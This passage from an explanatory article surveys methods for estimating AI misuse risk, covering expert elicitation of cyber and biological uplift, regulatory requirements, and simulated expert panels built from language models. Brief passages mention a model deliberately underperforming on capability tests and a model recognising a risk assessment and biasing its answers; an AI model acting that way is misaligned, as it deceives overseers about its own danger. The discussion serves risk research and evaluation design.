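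The retailer must still decide whether to buy the fix, and a manager who receives three numbers may pick the one that suits her budget. She may also mistake the range for a measure of the total uncertainty, although all three raters may be wrong in the same direction.

A team can report the spread of estimates and still reach a decision. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* proposes a similar division of work for scientific journals, in which reviewers follow a procedure like IDEA and editors base their decisions on a transparent combination of the reviewers' opinions. The retailer could choose its formula for combining estimates before anyone votes, so that nobody can pick one to get a preferred result. The facilitator would then report the combined figure, the individual estimates and the main reason they differ, and the risk owner would sign the decision.

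## What happened when experts put numbers on AI misuse?

Every threat on the retailer's list is an attack on the retailer's own system. A language model can also harm people who have never used it, for instance by helping a criminal break into a company. For this kind of harm, raters assess uplift, which is how much using an AI system increases an attacker's reach, damage or chance of success. The rater is usually the model's developer, who knows the model well but knows much less about the criminals, their victims or the victims' defences.

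Developers have mostly tested what their models can do and added safeguards when a model passed a certain level of ability. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, object that ability is only a source of risk. If criminals can already buy malware cheaply, a model that writes excellent malware adds little risk. A mediocre model could still add a lot by encouraging many more people to attempt attacks.

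### SaferAI's six steps

Murray and his co-authors work at SaferAI, a French non-profit organisation. Their method has six steps, which they have tried mainly on cyberattacks:

1. Choose the scenarios. Types of attacker, target and attack method gave 560 possible combinations. The researchers kept nine, mostly familiar kinds of attack that AI seemed likely to make worse.
2. Split each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The chance of success is itself a series of steps, taken from MITRE's ATT&CK library.
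3. Set a baseline by estimating each factor for attackers who get no real help from AI, using incident reports, crime statistics and expert review.
4. Pick indicators of a model's ability. So far these are benchmark scores, because benchmarks are cheap to run on every new model.
5. Ask experts how the factors would change if attackers had a model of a given ability.
6. Run a simulation that combines the answers into a range for the yearly damage.

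The researchers used two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 exercises from hacking competitions and lists how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. In step 5, the experts make a separate estimate for each task, assuming it is the hardest the model can reliably solve. Once the experts have done this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, the researchers can use any later model's score to look up its estimated risk.

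Murray and colleagues ran one small check of step 3. They secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a baseline, along with the reasons for them, and sent it to an expert reviewer, who objected to all three. This suggests he read carefully, though a reviewer can spot an implausible number without knowing the right one.

Deciding how finely to divide an attack is harder. An expert can think clearly about a narrow step, and it is easier to match to a benchmark. But attackers may find a route that the chosen steps leave out, which a broad question ("Will they get in?") would have covered. Two experts may also picture different routes, so their combined answers may not describe any attack that could happen.

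### How the estimates multiply

The method uses this formula for each scenario:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

If an attack has three necessary steps, A, B and C, its chance of success is:

P(success) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

Here is an invented example:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 20 | 25 |
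| Attempts per attacker per year | 10 | 12 |
| Chance that step A succeeds | 50% | 60% |
| Chance that B succeeds, given A | 40% | 50% |
| Chance that C succeeds, given A and B | 50% | 60% |
| Chance that the whole attack succeeds | 10% | 18% |
| Damage per success | $100,000 | $110,000 |
| Expected yearly damage | $2.0 million | $5.9 million |

None of the six inputs rises by more than 25%, but the expected damage nearly triples. Errors multiply in the same way, so an expert who overestimates all six inputs by 25% will overestimate the damage almost fourfold.

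### The pilot

In March 2025, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues published a pilot of step 5, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. They considered a criminal group that has tricked its way into a large American company, and they asked experts only about the next step, developing and deploying malware. Professional forecasters in another study had put the group's chance of success without a language model at 25%. The experts assumed that the group could get round any safeguards on the model.

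The researchers invited 20 people who knew both cybersecurity and AI. Eleven accepted, but two could not attend and two left after the first hour, so seven answered every question. The researchers excluded the answers of two experts who had misread the question. From the third task onwards, the published estimates come from five people.

The workshop was held online and lasted two hours. The experts made estimates for five Cybench tasks, which had taken the fastest human teams between seven minutes and five and a half hours. They had 15 minutes for each task: seven and a half to read about it and make an estimate, five to discuss it, and two and a half to revise.

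The experts estimated that the models of the time would raise the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%. They estimated that a model that could solve the hardest tasks would raise it to between 40% and 65%.

Much of the width of that second range comes from a disagreement between the two discussion groups. One group reasoned that many criminals have limited skills, so a model that solves hard technical problems would help them a lot. The other thought that competition exercises are too tidy to be much of a guide to real malware, which involves many connected problems, and that few criminals know how to get the best out of a model.

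Discussion did little to close the gap between the two groups. On the second task, the first group's estimates ranged from 35% to 55% before discussion and from 35% to 45% afterwards. The second group's ranged from 25% to 30% before and from 27% to 28% afterwards. Estimates converged within each group, but the difference between the groups' averages shrank only from about 16 percentage points to 14. If the researchers had run only the second group, they would have seen near-perfect agreement on a figure well below the first group's average.

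Discussion may have helped more with misunderstandings. On the first and easiest task, one expert answered 75%, then dropped to 30% after hearing from the others, who had all said between 25% and 35%.

There are other reasons not to rely on these numbers. The tasks came in order of difficulty, and some participants said they felt pushed to raise their estimate each time. Participants also asked how good the company's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve a task every time or just once. The researchers noticed that people made different assumptions about these things, the same problem the retailer's facilitator has with "How likely is prompt injection?".

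### Nine experts with fifty questions each

For the larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The experts estimated the factors for one complete scenario, in which a criminal group attacks small businesses with ransomware, locking up their data and threatening to publish it. Each expert had to make about 50 estimates, one for each of ten factors at five levels of AI ability. They answered the four-part question and gave their reasons each time, and went through both rounds of the IDEA procedure over weeks or months.

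The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. As the hypothetical model became more capable, their disagreement about quantities grew, while their disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. Some of this difference probably reflects real uncertainty about how a very capable model would affect crime. Some may arise because a probability can't go above 100%, while nobody knows the upper limit on the number of attackers.

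Wide ranges for quantities have a large effect on the result. To turn an expert's answers into a distribution, the researchers fit a curve whose average is:

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

Suppose an expert thinks 20 attackers is the most likely number, and the fitted curve runs from 10 to 200. The average is then 48, more than twice the expert's best guess, mostly because the upper limit is so high. In the ransomware scenario, the average yearly damage with AI lay above the middle half of the simulated results. A reader who sees only the average sees a figure that depends heavily on a few extreme possibilities.

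The researchers also examined whether experts were less certain when they disagreed with the others. For each answer, they measured the width of the expert's range and the distance between the expert's best guess and the group's average. They then calculated the rank correlation between the two for each expert, which is 1 if the expert's range always widens as the best guess gets further from the average, and 0 if there is no such tendency. The nine correlations were between 0.08 and 0.80, with a mean of 0.38.

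The scores measure coherence, not accuracy. An expert with a low score may be overconfident, or may know something the others don't and be right to give a narrow range far from the average. All nine experts could also score well while making the same mistake. Still, the spread of scores is a reason to doubt that "90% confident" meant the same thing to each expert.

Some answers look like mistakes. One expert apparently ignored the baseline and gave a figure three times lower. Another gave the same estimate for all five levels of ability. Fatigue may have contributed, since there were 50 estimates to make. A facilitator could catch such answers by asking about them before the second round.

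The estimates also assume that attackers have full access to the model and that defenders don't improve their defences in response. The first assumption is easy to adjust for. If safeguards gave attackers only a 50% chance of getting the model's help, the added risk would be about half as large. Adjusting for the second is harder because defenders can use AI too.

### The models have moved on

The models that both studies treated as current are now outdated. In May 2024, GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the Cybench tasks. Murray and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 55% in their last simulations, in October 2025. As of December 2026, the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and models have largely solved many of the benchmarks that were hard in 2025.

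The pilot's 40% to 65% is therefore probably a better guide to what its experts would expect of present models than its 30% to 35%. This is a legitimate use of the method, which Murray and colleagues designed to give estimates for models that did not exist yet. But once models can solve every task on a benchmark, further improvement no longer changes the score, and the researchers have to find a harder benchmark and question the experts again.

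### Scarce experts, linked steps and missing answers

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed methods like this one. Murray and other SaferAI researchers helped write it, so its objections come partly from people who want the method to succeed.

Few people know both AI and the relevant field, and a single scenario can take up to a month of their part-time work. SaferAI had human estimates of uplift for only one of its nine scenarios and used language models in the role of experts for the rest. The workshop participants also suggested superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, but some doubted that they could judge technical questions about a new kind of attack.

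Another difficulty is that the factors depend on each other. Suppose half of all criminal groups are skilled and succeed at each of three steps 80% of the time, while the other half succeed 20% of the time. The average success rate for each step is 50%, so someone who treats the steps as independent would put the chance of completing all three at 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%. The true figure is 26%, because a group that gets past the first step is probably skilled.

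SaferAI accounts for dependence between steps by asking experts for the chance of each step given success at the one before, which works if they make the adjustment in their heads. Its calculation leaves out other links, such as the one between an attack's chance of success and the number of criminals who attempt it, which should rise together. Adding every link would be impractical because ten factors form 45 pairs, and someone would have to estimate the strength of each link from very little data.

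A shared error can also affect every factor. If testers fail to bring out a model's full ability, or the model deliberately performs badly, its test score will be too low, and so will every estimate that depends on it.

The most serious objection is that nobody can check the estimates. The catastrophes that experts worry about most haven't happened, and records of ordinary attacks seldom show whether the attacker used AI. The baseline of attacks without AI is also getting harder to observe, because fewer attackers work without it. A modeller can test whether a small change in one input changes the result a lot, but a stable result may still be wrong.

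One of SaferAI's ransomware models implies that, once AI can solve all of BountyBench, each criminal group will carry out substantially more attacks that both lock and steal data. Murray and colleagues expect the increase to be large enough for security firms to notice. It would count against the model if no increase appeared, but the cause of any increase will be hard to establish because AI and criminal habits are both changing quickly.

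Jackson and colleagues also warn that adding up a few scenarios may give only a lower bound on the total risk, because it leaves out the scenarios nobody modelled. That makes such estimates a poor basis for declaring an AI model safe. They may still help in choosing between defences, because two risk models can give very different estimates of the yearly damage yet lead to the same conclusion about which defence would reduce it most.

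### Biological misuse

Researchers have put similar questions about biology to larger groups. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Participants estimated the overall probability directly, rather than building it up from attackers, attempts and steps, and then estimated how it would change if AI reached certain abilities.

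The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a laboratory problem-solving test. The experts were fairly optimistic about safeguards, according to a memo on the study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median estimate was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if developers also protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders.

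Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model matched them by April 2025, within months of the survey. To be consistent with their earlier answers, the experts should then have raised their estimate of the risk to about 1.5%.

A later survey gives some reason to doubt that they would have. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists after o3 had passed that mark. The median estimate for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%. The comparison is loose because the participants and the exact definition of an outbreak differed. Still, the estimates people give for a hypothetical AI capability may be a poor guide to what they will believe once AI has it.

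The same survey included a rare test of accuracy. An organisation called Active Site was running a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting basic laboratory tasks relevant to making a virus. Some had the internet, and others had the internet and the language models of mid-2025. Before the results came out, the forecasters predicted what share of each group would complete all three core tasks:

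| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists (median forecast) | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters (median forecast) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

These percentages amount to about five people in the first group and four in the second, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit from the models. The result is much harder to reconcile with the median forecast that about 20 people in the second group would succeed. The superforecasters came closest and the virologists did worst, but the groups of forecasters were small and the differences between them may be due to chance.

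Experts in the first study expected AI to reach high test scores later than it did, and forecasters in the second overestimated how much practical help it would give. This raises a doubt about SaferAI's method, because step 5 asks experts to infer practical help from test scores. The evidence comes from one biology trial with models that are now well over a year old, so it can't show how much today's models would help. It does show that a panel of well-qualified people can be badly wrong about uplift, and that a trial can reveal the error.

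After seeing the results, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, nine raised it and 30 left it unchanged, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with newer models and 5% without, which would raise their median estimate to about 0.7%. They evidently thought that laboratory skill matters, but that a novice would face other obstacles to causing an epidemic.

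### What regulators ask for

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already calls for estimates of this kind. The Code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its most demanding chapter covers "systemic" risks from the most advanced models, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. That chapter applies to the developers of those models, not to systems built on them, so it might cover the retailer's supplier but not the retailer's assistant.

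According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, a developer that signs the Code must write scenarios for each systemic risk, test the model, work out how the harm could occur and estimate the risk. It must then decide whether the risk is acceptable by its own criteria, and send a report to the EU's AI Office before it puts the model on the market.

The estimate must cover both the probability and the severity of harm, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. Validaitor, a compliance vendor, lists both risk matrices and probability distributions among the accepted formats, so a developer could submit a grid of likelihood and impact instead of an estimate like SaferAI's. Such grids can rank risks incorrectly.

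The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) says that signatories will often need methods that are at least "state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code doesn't define the state of the art in risk modelling, and that experts haven't agreed on what it is.

Californian law, as Jackson and colleagues describe it, requires developers of the most advanced models to assess risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and to publish their assessments. The law sets a threshold for how severe an event must be, but not for how unlikely it must be before a developer may go ahead. Aviation has had a probability limit for decades. Under US guidance from 1988, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flying hours.

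The AI Act's rules for these models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission could begin enforcing them a year later (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Developers who signed the Code must therefore already use their risk estimates to decide whether to release a model. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures from their nine scenarios for such decisions yet.

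## Can language models stand in for human raters?

Using a language model in place of experts, as SaferAI did for eight of its nine scenarios, is far cheaper. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) write in *Scalable Delphi* that a three-round Delphi study usually takes three to four months, but they reran the ransomware study with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in 11 minutes for about $11. Checking whether the answers are any good is harder, because people use expert panels mostly for questions whose answers nobody can look up.

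### How a simulated panel works

Suppose the retailer wants to know how likely a manual with hidden instructions is to trigger a refund. In the procedure of Lorenz and Fritz, which copies a Delphi study with people, it would go through these steps:

1. An analyst writes a briefing with the question, the assumptions and the evidence, such as earlier test results.
2. The analyst also writes several personas, which are short descriptions of imaginary experts. The five for cyber security include a malware analyst, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer.
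3. The model answers the briefing once for each persona, in separate conversations. Each answer contains an estimate, a plausible range and the reasons.
4. A further run of the model acts as mediator. It summarises the spread of the estimates and the main arguments for higher and lower values, without attributing them to any persona.
5. Each persona's conversation continues with this summary and a request to revise or confirm the estimate.
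6. The analyst combines the final estimates, using the mean for most quantities and the median for skewed ones such as the number of attackers.

Murray and colleagues used a shorter version for SaferAI's scenarios. They ran five personas on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and stopped after one round, because a second round had not noticeably improved the estimates in early trials. A human expert then checked all the results for implausible values.

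### Questions with known answers

Lorenz and Fritz tested their panels on three cyber security benchmarks: Cybench, BountyBench and CyberGym. In CyberGym, AI agents must write working exploits for 1,507 flaws in open-source software. Lorenz and Fritz hid one agent's score, showed the panel the other scores with descriptions of the agents, and asked it to estimate the hidden score. The table gives the average error in percentage points for GPT-5.1, for Claude Opus 4.1, and for guessing the average of the comparable scores.

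| Benchmark | Guessing the average | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 | Correlation with the true scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 12.3 | 5.7 | 6.1 | 0.97 and 0.95 |
| Cybench | 20.0 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 0.97 and 0.98 |
| CyberGym | 16.7 | 5.6 | 4.9 | 0.91 and 0.93 |

These estimates are good, and memorisation doesn't explain their accuracy. When the researchers asked for the Cybench scores without showing any others, the errors were about three to four times as large.

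The ranges were much worse, containing the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. The prompts specified a plausible range but no confidence level, so there is no exact target for these rates. But a retailer that treated these as 90% ranges would be badly misled.

The test also left out the mediator's summary and the second round, which make up half of the procedure. The five personas answered these questions once and the researchers averaged the results, so the accuracy figures don't show whether the omitted steps help.

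### Taking the evidence away

An estimator that works properly should become less accurate when it loses relevant evidence. Lorenz and Fritz repeated the test after removing the agents' names, the benchmark description, or both. With both removed, leaving only anonymous numbers, the correlation with the true scores was −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on CyberGym. With both included, it was 0.97 on Cybench and 0.92 on CyberGym.

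A model that knows nothing about a hidden score and guesses near the average of the others produces a negative correlation between its guesses and the true scores. Hiding the highest score lowers the average of the rest, so the guess is lowest when the true score is highest.

Nearly all of the improvement came from the agents' names, and the benchmark description hardly mattered. One rationale was that GPT-4o ranked below Claude 4.5 Sonnet and above o3-mini, so its score should fall between theirs. The panels were therefore good at placing a known AI model among other models. On CyberGym, their largest error came when the hidden agent had outscored every agent they could see, so they had to extrapolate beyond the known scores. SaferAI's questions about future models also require extrapolation.

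BountyBench shows how a high correlation can make an estimator look better than it is. Agents score far better at repairing flaws than at detecting them, so predicting the average for each type of task already gives a correlation of 0.79. Within a single type of task, the panels' correlation was 0.71.

New evidence also changed the estimates. When Lorenz and Fritz reran a well-known expert study of sea-level rise and added measurements published after it, GPT-5.1's median estimates fell by 11% to 28%. They do not claim that this was the right amount.

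### Simulated experts beside human ones

In SaferAI's malware pilot, the two human discussion groups differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's panel was within 5 points of the group with the higher estimates, and Opus 4.1's panel was 12.8 points from it. So a retailer that could afford only one small group of experts would face about as much uncertainty from which experts it chose as from using a model instead.

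Both simulated panels also stayed close to the experts on most of the probabilities in the ransomware study. The numbers of attackers and attacks were another matter. These are the final medians for the most capable hypothetical AI:

| | Baseline without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

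Multiplying the two rows gives roughly 12,000 attacks a year for the human experts, 8,400 for GPT-5.1 and 157,500 for Opus 4.1. The written reasons don't explain the difference, since both simulated panels named the same limits on growth, such as law enforcement and a saturated market.

Murray and colleagues compared their own simulated experts with the same nine people. The simulated estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. The simulated estimates of quantities were often lower than the human ones, by as much as 70%. These differences multiplied through the model, and the human experts expected an increase in total risk that was in some cases more than ten times what the simulated experts expected.

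One model's panel gave quantity estimates that roughly matched the experts', another's were far higher, and a third's were lower. The prompts and the number of rounds also differed, so the model may not be the only cause. Either way, the retailer couldn't correct for the bias by, say, doubling every simulated estimate.

The simulated experts also disagreed less with one another than the people did, and sometimes predicted less risk from a more capable AI. Those predictions were inconsistent, because the prompt specified that the more capable AI could do everything the weaker one could. Murray and colleagues suggest that the model may have responded to how relevant each benchmark task looked, or that their ranking of the tasks by difficulty was wrong. The people had seen all the tasks at once, which may have prompted them to make their estimates rise with task difficulty.

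For two of the nine scenarios, the simulated estimates even implied that the AI of the time reduced the expected damage. A reason given in some of the rationales was that AI tools would get in a skilled attacker's way. Narrow ranges also lowered the estimates. In the earlier example, with a best guess of 20 attackers and a range of 10 to 200, narrowing the range to 10 to 40 would cut the average from 48 to 22. A simulated expert can therefore match the baseline's best guess and still cut the estimated risk by more than half by leaving out the extreme cases.

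### The ambiguous ransom

One gap between the human and simulated estimates in the ransomware study arose because most of the simulated personas started from a different figure for the average ransom across successful attacks. According to the worksheet, 30% of victims pay, and those who pay hand over $550,000 on average. The human experts started from $550,000. In each of the two simulated panels, four of the five personas started from 30% of that amount, or $165,000, to allow for victims who pay nothing.

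Lorenz and Fritz found this by reading the reasons behind the estimates. GPT-5.1's calculation appeared in a written rationale. Opus 4.1's appeared only in the reasoning it produced before answering, not in its rationales. When the researchers reworded the question to ask about victims who pay, every persona started within 6% of $550,000, but for the most capable AI, Opus 4.1's estimates still rose well above the human ones.

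Lorenz and Fritz treat the experts' reading as correct because it matches the amount the study meant to ask about. But a question about all successful attacks arguably includes victims who pay nothing, so the models' answer was reasonable. Scoring the panels only by their distance from the experts would have penalized the models for the study's unclear wording.

The second round made the problem worse. One Opus 4.1 persona had started from $550,000 and estimated $575,000. After the mediator's summary showed a much lower average, its estimate dropped to $275,000, with the explanation "I was an outlier on the high side for ransom." People in a Delphi study can also give way to the majority.

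Before the retailer's engineers meet, the facilitator could run a draft questionnaire through a model a few times and check the reasons it gives for signs that a question has two meanings. This would be useful even if she discarded all its ratings.

### Ratings on a scale

Most security teams want a score rather than a probability. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (Pinto, Labaki and Miani, 2026) asked 50 professionals and five models to rate the risk of an invented business partner from 0 (low) to 10 (high). The raters received the partner's answers to 18 questions, one for each of the CIS Controls, a widely used list of security measures. Fewer than half of the professionals worked in information security, and most of the rest had other jobs in IT.

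The models' average rating was 1.94 and the people's was 3.60. The models' averaged ratings had a correlation of 0.81 with the people's, and the correlations for individual models ranged from 0.63 to 0.86. Much of the agreement comes from one question, about the partner's incomplete list of its software, which both groups rated highest by far. Without that question, the correlation falls from 0.81 to about 0.66.

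If the retailer investigated every item with an average rating above 3, it would investigate 15 of the 18 items using the people's ratings and three using the models'. A similar ranking is therefore little help to a team that uses a fixed cut-off.

Pinto and colleagues conclude that the models underestimate risk, but nobody knows the true risk of an invented company, and the human raters may have been too cautious. The raters also disagreed widely, with a standard deviation of 2.44, so many of them must have been further from the human average than the models were.

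Model raters can also check the quality of a threat model. *THREATFOREST* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Amazon Web Services that reads a program's source code and drafts attack trees with suggested defences. Three runs of a model then rate each item. One is told to be critical, another to penalise anything that doesn't fit the program, and the third to look for gaps and invented content. A fourth run checks the ratings and may only confirm or lower them, and human experts can correct the result.

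The three raters agreed 93% of the time on the five-level quality ratings, a figure not corrected for chance. Their kappa was 0.78 on whether the system had matched an attack step to the right entry in MITRE's ATT&CK library. A judge from another model family then rated a sample of 56 items. It came within one level of the panel on 97.6% of the quality ratings but gave the same level only about half the time. Its kappa with the panel on the ATT&CK entries was 0.70, but the sample contained only 14 of these entries, and the judge and panel agreed on 12.

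These raters judged whether a threat was well described, which is easier to check than how likely it is. The published scores also come from the panel itself, and Leo and colleagues have not measured how closely human experts would agree with one another.

Other tools produce risk ratings without much evidence that the ratings are right. Grofsky (2025) built AegisShield, which drafts a threat model and prompts a language model for DREAD scores. The main tests compared the tool's threats with expert-written ones in wording and content and checked whether it could link its threats to ATT&CK, but they did not cover the DREAD scores.

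### Why five personas are not five raters

Averaging ratings works because different people make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. A persona changes a model's instructions but not its training data or weights, so most mistakes are common to all the personas. If the retailer's briefing leaves out whether the refund service checks the order record, the ratings from the malware analyst and compliance officer personas will probably rest on the same assumption.

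Suppose a simulated expert's typical error combines 10 percentage points that all the personas share with 3 that differ between them. One persona's typical error is then √(10² + 3²), or about 10.4 points. Averaging five personas reduces it to √(10² + 3²/5), or about 10.1, and averaging 500 would reduce it only to about 10.

In the ransomware study, Lorenz and Fritz found that two personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average in the first round, while the same persona on two models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's summary, the personas were only 0.5 points apart, but the models still differed by 4.4. The close agreement at the end therefore comes largely from the procedure itself. A manager who saw five estimates between 9% and 11% might take them for near-certainty, even though another model would have given a different answer. Lorenz and Fritz recommend looking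 instead at the spread in the first round and the differences between models.

Using several models helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. Kohli then calculated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

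effective judges = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation of their errors)

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, adding more models could never raise this above 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% for nine independent judges of the same quality. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong on one item in eleven. Giving more weight to the better models recovered at most 11% of the shortfall.

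*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten models, which together provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Changing the model family or prompt style did not remove the shared errors.

Both studies used tasks with right and wrong answers, so their figures don't transfer directly to risk estimates. People also share errors, especially if they have the same training or have just talked to each other. But five engineers may know different things about the retailer's system, while five personas given the same briefing all have the same information about it.

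### From agreement to accuracy

The case for simulated experts rests on evidence that their estimates resemble those of human experts and are accurate where somebody can check them.

A simulated panel that perfectly matches human raters is only as accurate as they are. If one had matched the forecasters in the trial with laboratory novices, it would have overestimated the language models' help as badly as they did. The panels may also resemble people for reasons other than good judgement. Language models learn from text that security experts write, and in these studies they received the same baseline as the people. If the baseline is 50% and the experts answer 53%, someone who repeats the baseline is within 6% of their answer. The panels agreed with people most closely near the baseline and least closely far from it.

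Accuracy on benchmarks is better evidence, since the true answers are known. But predicting an AI agent's score requires knowledge of AI agents, while predicting ransomware damage requires knowledge of criminals, victims and the police, which the benchmark test didn't cover. Lorenz and Fritz present their tests as conditions that any reliable estimator must meet, so a panel that fails can be ruled out, but passing doesn't prove that it is accurate on the real questions. The main tests above used models from 2025. Newer models may well do better where the answers are known, but that wouldn't show how accurately they predict ransomware damage.

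The SaferAI workshop reached much the same view. Jackson and colleagues say it has not yet been shown that simulated estimates are accurate in absolute terms. They also see a circularity in asking AI models how dangerous AI models are. A capable model might recognise that it is taking part in a risk assessment and give answers that are biased in ways that are hard to detect. Even if a simulated panel did as well as people, policymakers might trust it less. They suggest combining human and simulated panels, with people overseeing the model's estimates.

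Researchers could test this more directly by collecting estimates from simulated panels before the results of an uplift trial come out, as the forecasters' survey did with people, and scoring both sets of estimates against the results. The retailer can do the same on a small scale by asking a model and its own engineers how many of the red team's 200 e-mails will get a refund.
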